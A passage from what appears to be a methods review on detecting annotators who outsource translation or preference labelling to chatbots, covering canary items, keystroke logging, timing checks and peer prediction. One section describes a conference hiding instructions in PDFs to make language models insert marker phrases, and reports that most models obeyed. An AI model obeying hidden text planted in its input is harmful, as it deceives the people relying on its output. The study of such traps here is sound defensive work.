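The other assumption is that the 5% rate is accurate. A test on 20 speakers could not rule out a true rate of 14% among honest translators, and at that rate two hits raise the suspicion to about 71% instead of 95%. A false hit also becomes more likely as the pool grows. With ten honest annotators and a 5% rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them hits any given canary.

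### When honest annotators sound like the tool

Some honest annotators will produce the same rendering as the tool. People in one district may translate the name Mercy Hill, or a word that sounds wrong in the capital may be normal elsewhere. The FLORES corrections show that usage can vary even within one dataset. The Zulu translators wrote January as "January", "uJanuwari" and "uMasingana". A canary that treated one of these forms as a sign of machine translation would wrongly flag annotators who normally use it.

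Borrowed words carry a similar risk. The Northern Sotho reviewers replaced "pabamente", from the English "pavement", with existing Sotho terms and suggested that the translator might have picked up a habit of borrowing unfamiliar English words. Annotators can also learn phrases from translation tools, or from the machine-translated pages that make up much of the web in some languages, and then use them when translating without a tool.

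As with repeated detector flags, a second hit may have the same innocent cause as the first. If the 5% of honest speakers who translate Mercy Hill literally do the same with every place name, checking a second place name will flag the same people, and the probability will stay at 50%. The team should therefore combine different kinds of items, such as a name and an idiom, and check whether the same supervised speakers trigger both.

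Canaries also stop working over time. When a tool's developer fixes the error, people who use the tool will pass the item, and a team that hasn't noticed will count each pass as evidence of honesty. Rerunning every canary through the tools for each new batch prevents this.

Leaks are harder to prevent because annotators in a small language community often know one another. If they discuss the Mercy Hill item, those who use translation tools will correct the name by hand and paste the rest of the output. A team can reduce the risk by keeping spare items, giving different items to different people and never publishing those still in use.

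Sentences from public benchmarks make especially poor canaries. Yemanberhan and colleagues warn that modern translation systems may have seen some low-resource benchmarks in training. A tool might then reproduce the published human translation, removing the difference the canary relies on. Such a reproduced translation could also make honest work look copied in an engine-match check.

### Trials of planted items

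No trial of canary items in low-resource annotation appears to have been published. *Milimili. Collecting Parallel Data via Crowdsourcing* (2023) describes the nearest example, an exam for people who check translations. They judged ten translations, two of which were word-for-word renderings from an online dictionary. The exam tests whether someone can recognise a bad translation, but not whether they outsource their own work.

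Surveys provide more direct evidence, though only about chatbots and English. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited 250 people in the United States on two crowdsourcing platforms, Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with and what shape a red ball is. They then compared 46 people they suspected of using a chatbot with 153 others, leaving out a group who could not copy and paste. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from their figures.

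| Answer | Suspected chatbot users | Others | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with a scientist | 35% | 0.7% | 53 |
| More than one word about the ball | 41% | 6% | 7 |
| The ball is a "sphere" or "spherical" | 80% | at most 31% | at least 2.6 |

The ratio of 53 is very uncertain because only one person in the comparison group chose a scientist. Xu and Malkin also didn't know who had used a chatbot, so they based their suspicions on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions. Their figures imply that 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others from Prolific, so some of the differences between the groups may be due to differences between the platforms' users. They also identified the telling answers largely from the same data, and such patterns usually look weaker in a new sample.

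A larger trial used hidden instructions instead of difficult questions. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine-learning conference ICML checked reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers hid text in each paper's PDF telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being chosen. A review was therefore very unlikely to contain both phrases by accident.

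The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people, and someone inspected each one by hand. In earlier tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The check still worked on some people even though the method was public for almost the whole review period, but it probably caught mainly careless users, and the trial can't show how many others avoided it.

Hidden text would work less well for translation. A chatbot might obey the hidden instruction, but a translation tool would probably translate it, and the annotator would see an unexpected sentence in the output. Visible instructions could change how honest people behave, which is why *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends hiding such traps from human participants.

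Hidden traps are also controversial. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes one critic who calls them a "poor mechanism" that blames reviewers for wider problems. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers strongly supported it. An annotation team that depends on a few speakers' goodwill could avoid some of the resentment by telling them that some items are checks, without saying which, and paying the same for those items as for the rest.

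A small trial could test canaries directly. Speakers would translate some items unaided and others with a tool of their choice, and the team would record which items were translated with a tool. This would measure both hit rates for the relevant speakers and tools, including how often speakers notice and correct the tool's mistakes.

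## Keystroke logs, pasting and timing

Text detectors, engine-match checks and canary items all depend on the finished submission. A team can also record how the annotator produced it. Doing so requires no scoring model or list of translation tools, and a pasted answer leaves much the same trace in Zulu as in English. But the record is useful only if the team knows how honest annotators type, and most research on that has studied students writing English on laptops.

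### What a process log records

A process log is a time-stamped list of events on the annotation page. A script records when the annotator presses and releases each key, copies or pastes text, and switches to another window. It can also record when each item opens and when the annotator submits it.

From these events, the team can measure pauses, count deletions and check whether the key presses could have produced the text. If an answer has 600 characters and the log contains 40 key presses, most of the text was entered another way, such as by pasting, dictation or a phone's word suggestions. Even if the writer typed every character, the log can't show where the ideas came from.

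### How composing differs from retyping

Composing a text involves planning, putting thoughts into words and revising. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) describes the trace each activity leaves. Planning produces pauses of about one to five seconds, often between sentences or before a complicated phrase. Putting a thought into words produces a burst of typing, usually about a clause long, with 100 to 200 milliseconds between keystrokes. Revising produces deletions, retyping and jumps to earlier parts of the text. People who retype a finished text plan and revise little, so their rhythm is steadier.

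Condrey also measures whether writers slow down before difficult words, by correlating the difficulty of each word with the pause before it. The correlation is typically 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for retyping. One way to measure difficulty is surprisal. Unlike measuring pauses and deletions, calculating surprisal requires a language model, so in Zulu a correlation based on it would have the same weakness as a probability-based detector.

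To build a classifier, researchers turn each log into a list of numbers. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (Roh, Kumar and Ngo, 2025) uses two kinds of features. Temporal features measure how long the writer holds down each key and how much time passes before the next. Rhythmic features describe pauses, bursts and deletions. Suppose an annotator types 42 characters, stops for three seconds, types 30 more and deletes nine. The log then contains one burst that ends in a pause and one that ends in a deletion. The researchers summarise such bursts by their number, average length and spread.

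The classifier learns from keystroke logs labelled by whether the writer composed or copied the text. Several recent studies use gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. One tree might separate logs with long pauses between sentences from the rest, then divide each group by how often the writer deleted text.

### Two experiments with crowd workers in 2023

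The best-known estimates of chatbot use among crowd workers date from the summer after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a text classifier on ChatGPT's summaries and on human summaries from an earlier study, then ran it on the workers' 46 summaries. It labelled 15 as machine-written at a strict threshold and 21 at a looser one, giving an estimate of 33% to 46%.

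The researchers used keystroke logs to check the classifier, which used only the summaries' text. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human-written. In 13 others, the longest passage shared with the abstract was less than a tenth of the abstract's length. The classifier labelled ten of these machine-written, which suggests that the workers had pasted a chatbot's text rather than pieces of the abstract.

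Pasting alone would have been a poor test, because workers pasted something in 41 of the 46 cases, including 26 of the 31 that the classifier labelled human at the strict threshold. Many were reusing difficult phrases from the abstract.

A follow-up in July 2023 used Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that about a third of 161 workers used a language model when nobody had told them not to. The classifier labelled 55% of summaries containing pasted text as machine-written, and 9% of the rest. Since 53% of workers pasted, a paste had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 for machine writing, if the classifier's labels are correct.

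The researchers then assigned 720 other workers at random to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked workers directly not to use a chatbot, and others only asked for a summary in the worker's own words. Some showed the abstract as an image or disabled pasting. The preprint by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gives the estimated share of language-model use in each version.

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
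|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either obstacle cut the estimate by over 40%. Each version had only about 80 workers, so each figure is uncertain by roughly four to seven percentage points.

Prevention also had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, perhaps because they avoided copying its wording. Disabling pasting removes one of the clearest signs of outsourcing, so it may reduce outsourcing but make the remaining cases harder to find. Teams can't rely on confessions either. Of 31 workers caught by strong signs, such as impossibly fast completion, only 11 admitted using ChatGPT.

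### Newer estimates

Estimates from 2025 differ more between platforms than between years. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports three Prolific studies from May to July 2025. A script flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and researchers then checked each case by hand.

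The lowest estimate comes from Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which describes a study of responses collected by 13 companies. Prolific funded that study and built the detection tool.

| Source | Sample | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | 50 people on Prolific | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 people on Mechanical Turk | 83.7% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | 928 people on Prolific | about 9% |
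| Retraction Watch | about 4,800 responses from 12 companies | under 1% |
| Retraction Watch | 400 responses from a 13th company | about 16% |

The 9% comes from studies that already tried to deter chatbot use. Other figures are higher partly because they measure something else. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users had used language models in some of their survey work, but this gives little indication of how often they did so. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* describes signs of chatbot use in up to 45% of submissions, but this is the highest rate that one laboratory saw. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had noticed machine-written responses. The others may have received none or may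 not have looked for them.

A flag with a likelihood ratio of 8 would be correct about 41% of the time at Prolific's base rate of 8%, and 98% of the time at Mechanical Turk's 83.7%. None of these studies covers annotators hired for a low-resource language. A chatbot's poor Zulu might discourage such annotators from using it, but the effort of typing Zulu might encourage them to.

### Which pastes are suspicious

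In Xu and Malkin's main analysis, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted text, so a single copy or paste is too common to be good evidence of chatbot use. They therefore used stricter rules, flagging people who both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, and people who pasted at least once per open question. They also counted anyone who admitted using a chatbot. The error rates of these rules are unknown because nobody could confirm who had used one.

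Window changes were less useful. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open questions. This agreed with their main rules for 79.9% of participants, but flagging no one would have agreed for 76.9%, because the main rules cleared 153 of the 199. Annotators also have good reasons to leave the page, such as checking a spelling or the meaning of an English word.

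Xu and Malkin advise against disabling pasting. When they tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and at least 27.5% may still have used a language model. They think disabling pasting might work better on other platforms.

Asking people not to use AI is easy, but the evidence that it works alone is weak. On Prolific, the share of people flagged fell from 8% to zero after such a request, but with only 50 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The request had a clearer effect on browser agents, which are programs that fill in web pages on a user's behalf. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for answers without AI. The Claude and Perplexity agents also identified themselves as AI in 61 of the 63 surveys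 they completed. Newer agents may behave differently.

### Known and unknown writers

If annotators retype a chatbot's answer, the log contains no paste, so the team has to rely on typing rhythm. Accuracy then depends on whether the classifier was trained on the same person's earlier typing.

For *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kundu, Mehta and colleagues asked 40 students to answer opinion and science questions, first unaided and then with tools such as ChatGPT. They also used two older datasets in which people wrote freely and retyped existing text. Their neural network, TypeNet, was right 82% of the time for writers in its training data and 64% to 67% for new ones. For new writers, it misclassified about 40% of each kind of text, so it would be of little use for screening recruits.

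*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) added 90 participants who paraphrased ChatGPT's answers. Gradient boosting had an F1 score of about 98% for known writers and 97% for new ones, compared with 77% and 69% for TypeNet.

The 97% may not reflect typing alone. In one of the older collections, everyone retyped excerpts from the same Steve Jobs speech. The classifier's features include average word length and nouns per sentence, so it could partly have learned to recognise the speech. Its scores also fell to about 76% on the paraphrased answers, where TypeNet reached 87%.

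Results were worse when the training and test data came from different experiments. One gradient-boosting classifier, trained on the older collections and tested on the students' ChatGPT experiments, had an F1 score of 72%, but it gave nearly every text the same label, misclassifying 95% of one kind and 1% of the other. An annotation team that downloads a ready-made keystroke classifier could easily get a similar result.

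Larger English studies are more encouraging. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) reports that researchers at the testing company ETS distinguished copied from composed essays with over 95% accuracy in a controlled experiment and over 90% in a large-scale assessment. Condrey, of the company Writerslogic, used essays by 4,971 people and tested each writer with a classifier trained on the others. The classifiers distinguished real composition from several kinds of copied or simulated typing with an AUROC of 0.83.

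All these studies used texts much longer than most justifications. Mehta and colleagues' gradient-boosting classifiers analyse 1,000 key presses at a time, enough for roughly 150 to 200 English words. A team would have to combine many short justifications to reach that number, and nobody appears to have tested whether this works.

### The Korean experiment

Roh and colleagues provide the main evidence outside English. They recruited 69 university students in Korea, with an average age of about 23. Each student answered six questions unaided, paraphrased ChatGPT's answers to six more and retyped its answers to another six. Most answers were 100 to 120 words long. They trained classifiers on data from some students and tested them on data from others, so all the results are for writers who weren't in the training data.

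The table shows results for gradient boosting, averaged over five random divisions of the students into training and test groups.

| What the student did | Labelled unaided, temporal features | Labelled unaided, rhythmic features |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote unaided | 95.2% | 82.9% |
| Paraphrased ChatGPT | 15.2% | 17.1% |
| Retyped ChatGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With temporal features, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.8% of honest work and caught all the retyped work. Retyped work is therefore about 21 times as likely to be flagged as honest work. If 5% of annotators retype everything, 53% of those flagged would be retyping. The 4.8% comes from only five errors in 105 judgments, and many students appear in more than one of the five test groups, so the true rate could be quite different.

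Each judgment also combined a student's answers to all six questions, about 600 words in total. This suits a team that wants to know whether someone outsources regularly, but it gives no error rate for a single answer.

When the researchers trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, or the reverse, accuracy with temporal features fell below 72%. Rhythmic features were more accurate, at 81% to 87%. Annotators switch between easy and hard items all the time, so a team would need training logs from both.

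The experiment also revealed faults in the logging. When students typed quickly, the software sometimes confused a plain Korean consonant with its doubled form because Shift was down when they released the key. It also recorded an "Unidentified" key after some students used Caps Lock to switch to English. The researchers found these errors because they knew what Korean typing should look like. A smaller language may lack the standard keyboards and widely used software that Korean has.

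### Fairness across groups

Most evidence on fairness comes from English writing tests. According to Condrey, a study by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that keystroke classifiers detected copied text about equally well across demographic groups, apart from small differences between men and women. These results are more encouraging than the early ones for text detectors, but good averages on a standard test don't represent many people.

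Condrey lists several groups who may type differently for reasons unrelated to copying. Second-language writers pause to find words, and slow typists may pause before every key. Older people, children and people with motor impairments type more slowly or less regularly. Blind writers who use a screen reader may work in ways the features don't capture at all.

Comparing each writer's pauses before hard and easy words helps account for differences in overall typing speed, because even slow typists can pause longer before hard words. But Condrey warns that second-language writers may pause at difficult words even when retyping, which would make their copying look like composing. Condrey recommends recording a baseline for each writer first, and testing thresholds from English separately before applying them to other writing systems.

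### Conditions that nobody has tested

Annotators in low-resource languages often work under conditions that these studies excluded. The effects in the next table are plausible, but none of the studies above measured them.

| Condition | Possible effect on an honest annotator's log |
|---|---|
| Phone with word suggestions | Far fewer key presses than characters |
| Dictation | Almost no key presses |
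| Software that converts Latin letters into another script | Key presses that don't match the text, and pauses to choose a word |
| No keyboard layout for some letters | Frequent pastes of one or two characters |
| Little practice typing the language | Long pauses within words |
| Shared phone or computer | Sudden changes in rhythm when another person takes over |
| Unreliable internet connection | Whole answers written elsewhere and pasted in |

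Several of these would trigger the rules described earlier. A rule against too few key presses could flag people who use word suggestions or dictation. Xu and Malkin's rule about pasting once per question could flag anyone who writes offline. They think few people write offline, since browsers have conveniences such as spell checking, but that reason doesn't apply if the browser has no spell checker for the language.

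Shared connections may also cause false suspicion. In the three Prolific studies, flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant. A shared location may be a useful sign in a large national sample, but ten annotators from the same town could simply be using the same office or café.

Translation is a separate problem because the studies compare people composing answers with people copying them. Honest translators look at a source text while they type, as people retyping a text do, and have less to plan because the content already exists. Some may draft on paper first, so their typing would be transcription. A classifier trained on essays might flag all of these translators.

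A team could test for these problems by asking annotators how they normally type and recording a supervised session on the same device. If half the pool uses phones, thresholds based on laptop typing would help little.

### Timing when the submission is only a label

A preference label takes one click, so there is no typing to analyse. The log may still record how long the annotator spent on the item and whether they copied the answers or left the page. No published study appears to have tested whether these records reveal outsourced preference labels.

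The simplest check is a reading-time floor, the shortest time in which someone could have read the material. If an item has W words and the fastest plausible reading speed is r words per minute, the floor is W/r minutes. A 40-word prompt with two 150-word answers has 340 words, so at an assumed 400 words per minute the floor is 51 seconds.

The reading speed should be measured on supervised readers of the same language. Zulu words carry more meaning than English words, so people read fewer of them per minute, and a speed measured on English would make the minimum reading time too short.

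Annotators can have good reasons to work faster than even a well-chosen time floor. An expert may notice in the first sentence that one answer is in broken Swahili and choose the other within ten seconds. Annotators also need to read a prompt only once when several items share it. A label made in less time than the floor therefore suggests that the annotator did not read everything, which is a problem only if the task required a full reading.

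A minimum completion time can also miss outsourcing, because copying two answers into a chatbot or translation tool takes time. Results from writing tasks are mixed. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, people who admitted using a chatbot spent 21.9% less time than the rest. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users took longer (a median of 607 seconds versus 372), though the difference could be due to chance.

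Xu and Malkin's survey also suggests that careless clicking may be as big a problem as outsourcing. Only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of others, although chatbots answered the question easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. An annotator who outsources justifications might also click through preference labels without reading.

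Comparing annotators with their own usual pace avoids penalising people who are always fast. Suppose an annotator normally spends 0.25 seconds per word, then labels 60 items in a row at 0.08. On a logarithmic scale, the change is

ln(0.08/0.25) = −1.14.

If the annotator's times normally vary by about 0.3 on this scale, the new pace is below normal by 3.8 times the usual variation. One such item means little, but 60 in a row suggest that something changed. The cause could be tiredness, an easier batch or a different person doing the work. This method can't catch someone who has outsourced the work since the first day unless the baseline comes from a supervised session.

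Slow connections distort both checks if the team's server does the timing. A page that takes 20 seconds to load adds 20 seconds to the apparent reading time. If a phone stores labels while offline and uploads them together, 30 careful decisions may seem to have taken one minute. The annotator's device should therefore do the timing, starting when both answers are visible. Even then, it is better to treat an unusual time as a reason to examine the labels than as evidence of outsourcing.

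### Consent and privacy

Typing rhythm can identify people. Hao and Fauss describe a study of 3,110 people who took a writing test twice. The team used a classifier to compare keystroke features and predict whether two essays came from the same person. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common, each error rate was 4.7%. This method could help a project detect that someone has sold an account. But it also means that a keystroke log isn't anonymous just because the names have been removed, especially if it covers only ten people.

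A full log can contain far more than the team needs, including sentences the annotator deleted and private text pasted by mistake. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends recording only patterns of input, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and never sensitive content. Leaving out the text loses some evidence. Xu and Malkin, for example, could tell where one paste came from because it included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's page. As a compromise, a team could store the length and time of each paste but not the text.

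Condrey suggests rounding times down to the nearest five milliseconds. This changes a one-second pause by at most 0.5% and a 100-millisecond interval by up to 5%, so it mainly blurs the fine detail that identifies people. But Condrey projects the privacy benefit rather than measuring it. Average speed within words, one of the most stable features in the ETS study, would probably survive the rounding and might be enough to tell ten annotators apart.

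Annotation teams should get consent before they start recording. Xu and Malkin told participants on a form that they would record what participants typed, where they clicked and their internet addresses, and everyone was paid in full, including anyone who came under suspicion. A team should also explain who can see the logs, when it will delete them and whether they can affect pay. Roh and colleagues describe an earlier study of a programming course that required students to submit keystroke logs with their code. The students felt less tempted to plagiarise, but some reported anxiety and privacy concerns. Annotators who depend on the income may find it hard to refuse, so the team could offer supervised sessions as an alternative.

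Annotators should have access to their own logs, because the logs can also help clear them. If a text detector flags a Zulu answer but the log shows 12 minutes of typing, with long pauses between sentences and several rewritten phrases, simple copying is much less likely.

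## When the submission is only a choice between two answers

An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and follows its advice submits only a choice, which an honest annotator could easily have made too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of how researchers use language models as judges, cites English tests in which GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time.

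Suppose a chatbot picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. Even with both exact rates, Schnell's ideal detector would misjudge the source of 42.5% of single labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary text classifiers on this problem using HelpSteer3, a dataset of answer comparisons scored from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Given four labels at a time, a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an AUROC of only 0.645. Adding the text of the judged answers did not help (0.634), and general language models did no better than guessing.

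The same classifier reached 0.996 on HelpSteer2, where each answer has five scores, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. People and models give different combinations of scores, and RoBERTa could learn the difference from the numbers alone, but a single choice between two answers contains no such combination.

### Linking labels to the answers

Language models have known biases when they judge answers, such as favouring long ones regardless of quality. Li and colleagues built J-Detector to find these biases by relating each label to measurable features of the two answers.

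A program first counts each answer's words and sentences, measures how varied the vocabulary is, estimates reading difficulty, analyses the grammar and counts hedges such as "possibly". A small language model, Qwen3-8B, scores each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. J-Detector then calculates how the two answers differ on these features. Finally, a classifier built from many decision trees learns which combinations of differences and labels are typical of models.

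If several labels come from the same source, J-Detector adds up the classifier's outputs, which are on a log-odds scale. This amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios. In the length example, choosing the longer answer has a ratio of 70/55, or 1.27, and choosing the shorter one has a ratio of 30/45, or 0.67. An annotator who chooses the longer answer in 12 of 16 comparisons gets a combined ratio of

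(70/55)¹² × (30/45)⁴ ≈ 3.6.

An honest annotator who likes long answers would produce the same evidence. Choosing the longer answer in 70 of 100 comparisons would give a ratio of about 112. More labels reduce the effect of chance, but they can't distinguish a chatbot's preference from a similar human one.

### How much each kind of information helps

The table shows how J-Detector's F1 score changed when Li and colleagues varied one condition at a time.

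| Change | Dataset | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 label to 16 | HelpSteer3 | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| From a seven-step scale to a three-step one | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| From five scores per judgment to one | Reviews for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | 97.2% | 72.3% |
| From one judge model to a mixture | HelpSteer2 | 99.8% | 66.9% |

Even at 85.0% accuracy, a flag would be weak evidence against a person. If the test had equal numbers of human and model groups, and J-Detector made both kinds of mistake equally often, it would flag 15% of the human groups and 85% of the model ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. If 5% of groups came from a model, only 23% of flags would be correct.

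The three-step scale merges all strengths of preference into "first", "tie" and "second". Many teams might choose such a scale because it is quick to use, but J-Detector performed close to chance with it. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer therefore makes outsourcing easier to detect.

The mixed-judge condition is the most realistic one for a team whose annotators choose their own chatbots. Li and colleagues mixed labels from up to ten models in both the training and test data, so the drop occurred even though J-Detector was trained on examples from the same models.

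Written comments can add evidence. In a test on conference reviews with only 60 training examples, J-Detector scored 64.4%, a text classifier scored 67.2%, and the two together scored 74.6%. A team that collects written justifications could try the same combination, although in a low-resource language the text classifier would have the weaknesses described earlier.

### Why models with human-like preferences are harder to detect

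Li and colleagues summarise what makes a group of labels detectable in one formula:

detectability = 1 − exp(−β m d log S Δ²).

Here m is the number of labels, d is the number of scores in each, and S is the number of possible values. Δ measures how far apart the human and model labels are. It is 0 if both sources give each label at the same rate and 1 if they have no labels in common. β is a constant that depends on the dataset and the model.

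If the gap Δ between a model's preferences and people's preferences is halved, a detector needs four times as many labels, because Δ is squared. The number of possible values matters less. By the formula, if Δ stays the same, a team that records only "first" or "second" needs about 2.8 times as many labels as one that uses a seven-step scale.

The formula assumes independent labels, which an annotator with fixed habits does not produce, but its prediction about Δ fits the experiments. Li and colleagues compared 20 judge models and found that those with higher scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, were harder to detect. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that people like, and a model that has learned those preferences will tend to make the same choices as people. Within the Llama and Qwen families, larger models were also harder to detect.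 The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so today's leading chatbots may be even harder to detect, at least in English.

Research on other labelling tasks suggests the same. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models agreed with human coders about as closely as the coders agreed with each other. Crowd workers, whom the researchers had prevented from copying and pasting, agreed with the coders less. An honest non-expert's answers may therefore look more unusual than a model's. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a formal test of whether a model can replace one member of a group without measurably changing how well the group agrees. If a model passes, the replacement can't be detected from the group's overall agreement.

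### Whose labels counted as human

J-Detector's results on HelpSteer3 may not apply to individual annotators, because each published overall label is an average of three people's judgments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that three to five people judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three judgments that agreed most, rounded the result to a whole number, and removed pairs on which even those three disagreed widely.

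Li and colleagues list the HelpSteer3 label as "overall", so they appear to have used these averages. If so, J-Detector learned to distinguish models from a filtered consensus of three people. The annotators had no option for a tie, so a label of 0 could come only from averaging, whereas the models could choose 0 directly. A "human" group of 16 labels would also not reflect any one person's habits. We therefore don't know how often J-Detector would flag a single honest annotator.

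Annotators' training also affects how they use the scale. In the General, STEM and Code parts of HelpSteer3, labels clustered near −2 and 2, while in the multilingual part they clustered near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies supplying the annotators may have trained them differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A detector trained on one company's annotators could wrongly flag another company's annotators as machines because they had followed different instructions.

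Language coverage is also limited. Wang and colleagues say that HelpSteer2's preference data has only English prompts. About a fifth of HelpSteer3 is multilingual, covering 13 widely used languages, none of them African. Chinese makes up 30.2% of that part, while Indonesian has the smallest share at 2.1%, or about 170 comparisons. Li and colleagues do not report results by language.

Several of J-Detector's features also seem designed for English. Counting words works in Zulu, but the list of hedges does not. The reading-difficulty formula depends on word length, which doesn't indicate the same difficulty in a language where one word can express a whole phrase. Comparing two answers in the same language cancels part of this distortion, but the grammar analysis and Qwen3-8B's scores would still depend on how well the parser and the model handle that language.

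### Agreement that a model cannot explain

Peer prediction scores people by how their answers relate to other people's, without needing the correct answers. It requires at least two people to label some of the same items. Simple agreement is a poor measure because annotators who copy the same chatbot agree with one another almost all the time and may also agree well with honest colleagues. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the preference data it studied, GPT-4's labels were more strongly related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

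Zhang and colleagues therefore measure only the agreement that remains after accounting for a language model's label. Let a and b be two annotators' labels for the same pair of answers, and z the label from a model that the team runs itself. The expected score is

Σ_z P(z) Σ_{a,b} T(a,b,z) [P(a,b | z) − P(a | z) P(b | z)].

The expression in square brackets is how often two labels occur together minus how often they would if the annotators were unrelated, given the model's label. T is 1 for combinations that occur more often than chance and 0 for the rest. For a choice between A and B, T is normally 1 when the two labels match.

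In practice, the program estimates this score by sampling:

1. The team runs a language model on the comparisons and records its labels.
2. For each comparison an annotator labelled, the program picks a random colleague who labelled it too, and adds one point if their labels match.
3. The program then picks another comparison that the colleague labelled and on which the model gave the same label as before. It subtracts one point if the annotator's original label matches the colleague's label there.
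4. It averages the points separately for each model label, then combines the averages according to how often the model gives each label.

The subtraction removes agreement unrelated to the particular comparison. Without it, an annotator could score well by always giving the most common label.

### A worked example

For example, on ten comparisons where the team's model chose A, two honest annotators each chose A six times, while copiers chose A every time. "Expected agreement" is the rate at which the labels would match if the annotators' choices were unrelated.

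| Pair of annotators | Both chose A | Both chose B | Disagreed | Agreement | Expected agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 5 | 3 | 2 | 80% | 52% | 0.28 |
| One honest annotator and one copier | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The honest annotators' expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. They score well because they often rejected the model's choice on the same comparisons, which suggests both noticed something the model missed. The copiers agree perfectly, but the model's label fully explains their agreement. The overall scores are unchanged if the ten comparisons where the model chose B follow the same pattern.

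### What the method assumes

Real copiers don't score exactly zero, because a chatbot can give one label to the annotator and another to the team. Suppose the model usually chooses A on a difficult pair but chooses B when the team runs it. Two copiers may both submit A, and the program will count this as agreement that the model does not explain.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method works against almost any form of cheating if the team's model labels satisfy two strict conditions. First, once the team knows its own model's label, a copier's label must add almost no information about the right answer. Second, once the team knows both its own model's label and the right answer, copiers' labels must be almost unrelated to one another. Neither condition generally held in the paper's tests, even when the team and the copiers used the same model.

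A weaker assumption is enough against simple cheating, in which people judge some comparisons honestly and copy or guess the rest. It requires honest annotators to agree with one another, beyond what the model's label explains, more than copiers agree with honest annotators or with one another. This held in nearly all the tests where the team used the same model as the copier. The exception was GPT-4 on preference labels, where two GPT-4 copiers reached 0.256 and two people reached 0.225 on the paper's measure, which is twice the score above.

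The method also assumes that the comparisons are similar, the annotators are interchangeable, and human judgment is the standard. If models become better judges than people, agreement among people may reflect shared mistakes.

### Tests with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets. In one, five crowd workers labelled each of 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contains 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labelled by two ordinary annotators and two experts on a five-step scale. They treated the original labels as honest and replaced some annotators with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied a model's labels, some labelled at random, and others nearly always gave the most common label.

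The table gives average AUROCs for separating all these cheaters from the original annotators in the preference data. The number in brackets is the 10th percentile across trials. "Error-rate model" is an older method that estimates the right answers and each annotator's error rate together.

| Model that cheaters copied | Peer prediction given the model's label | Error-rate model | Simple agreement |
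|---|---|---|---|
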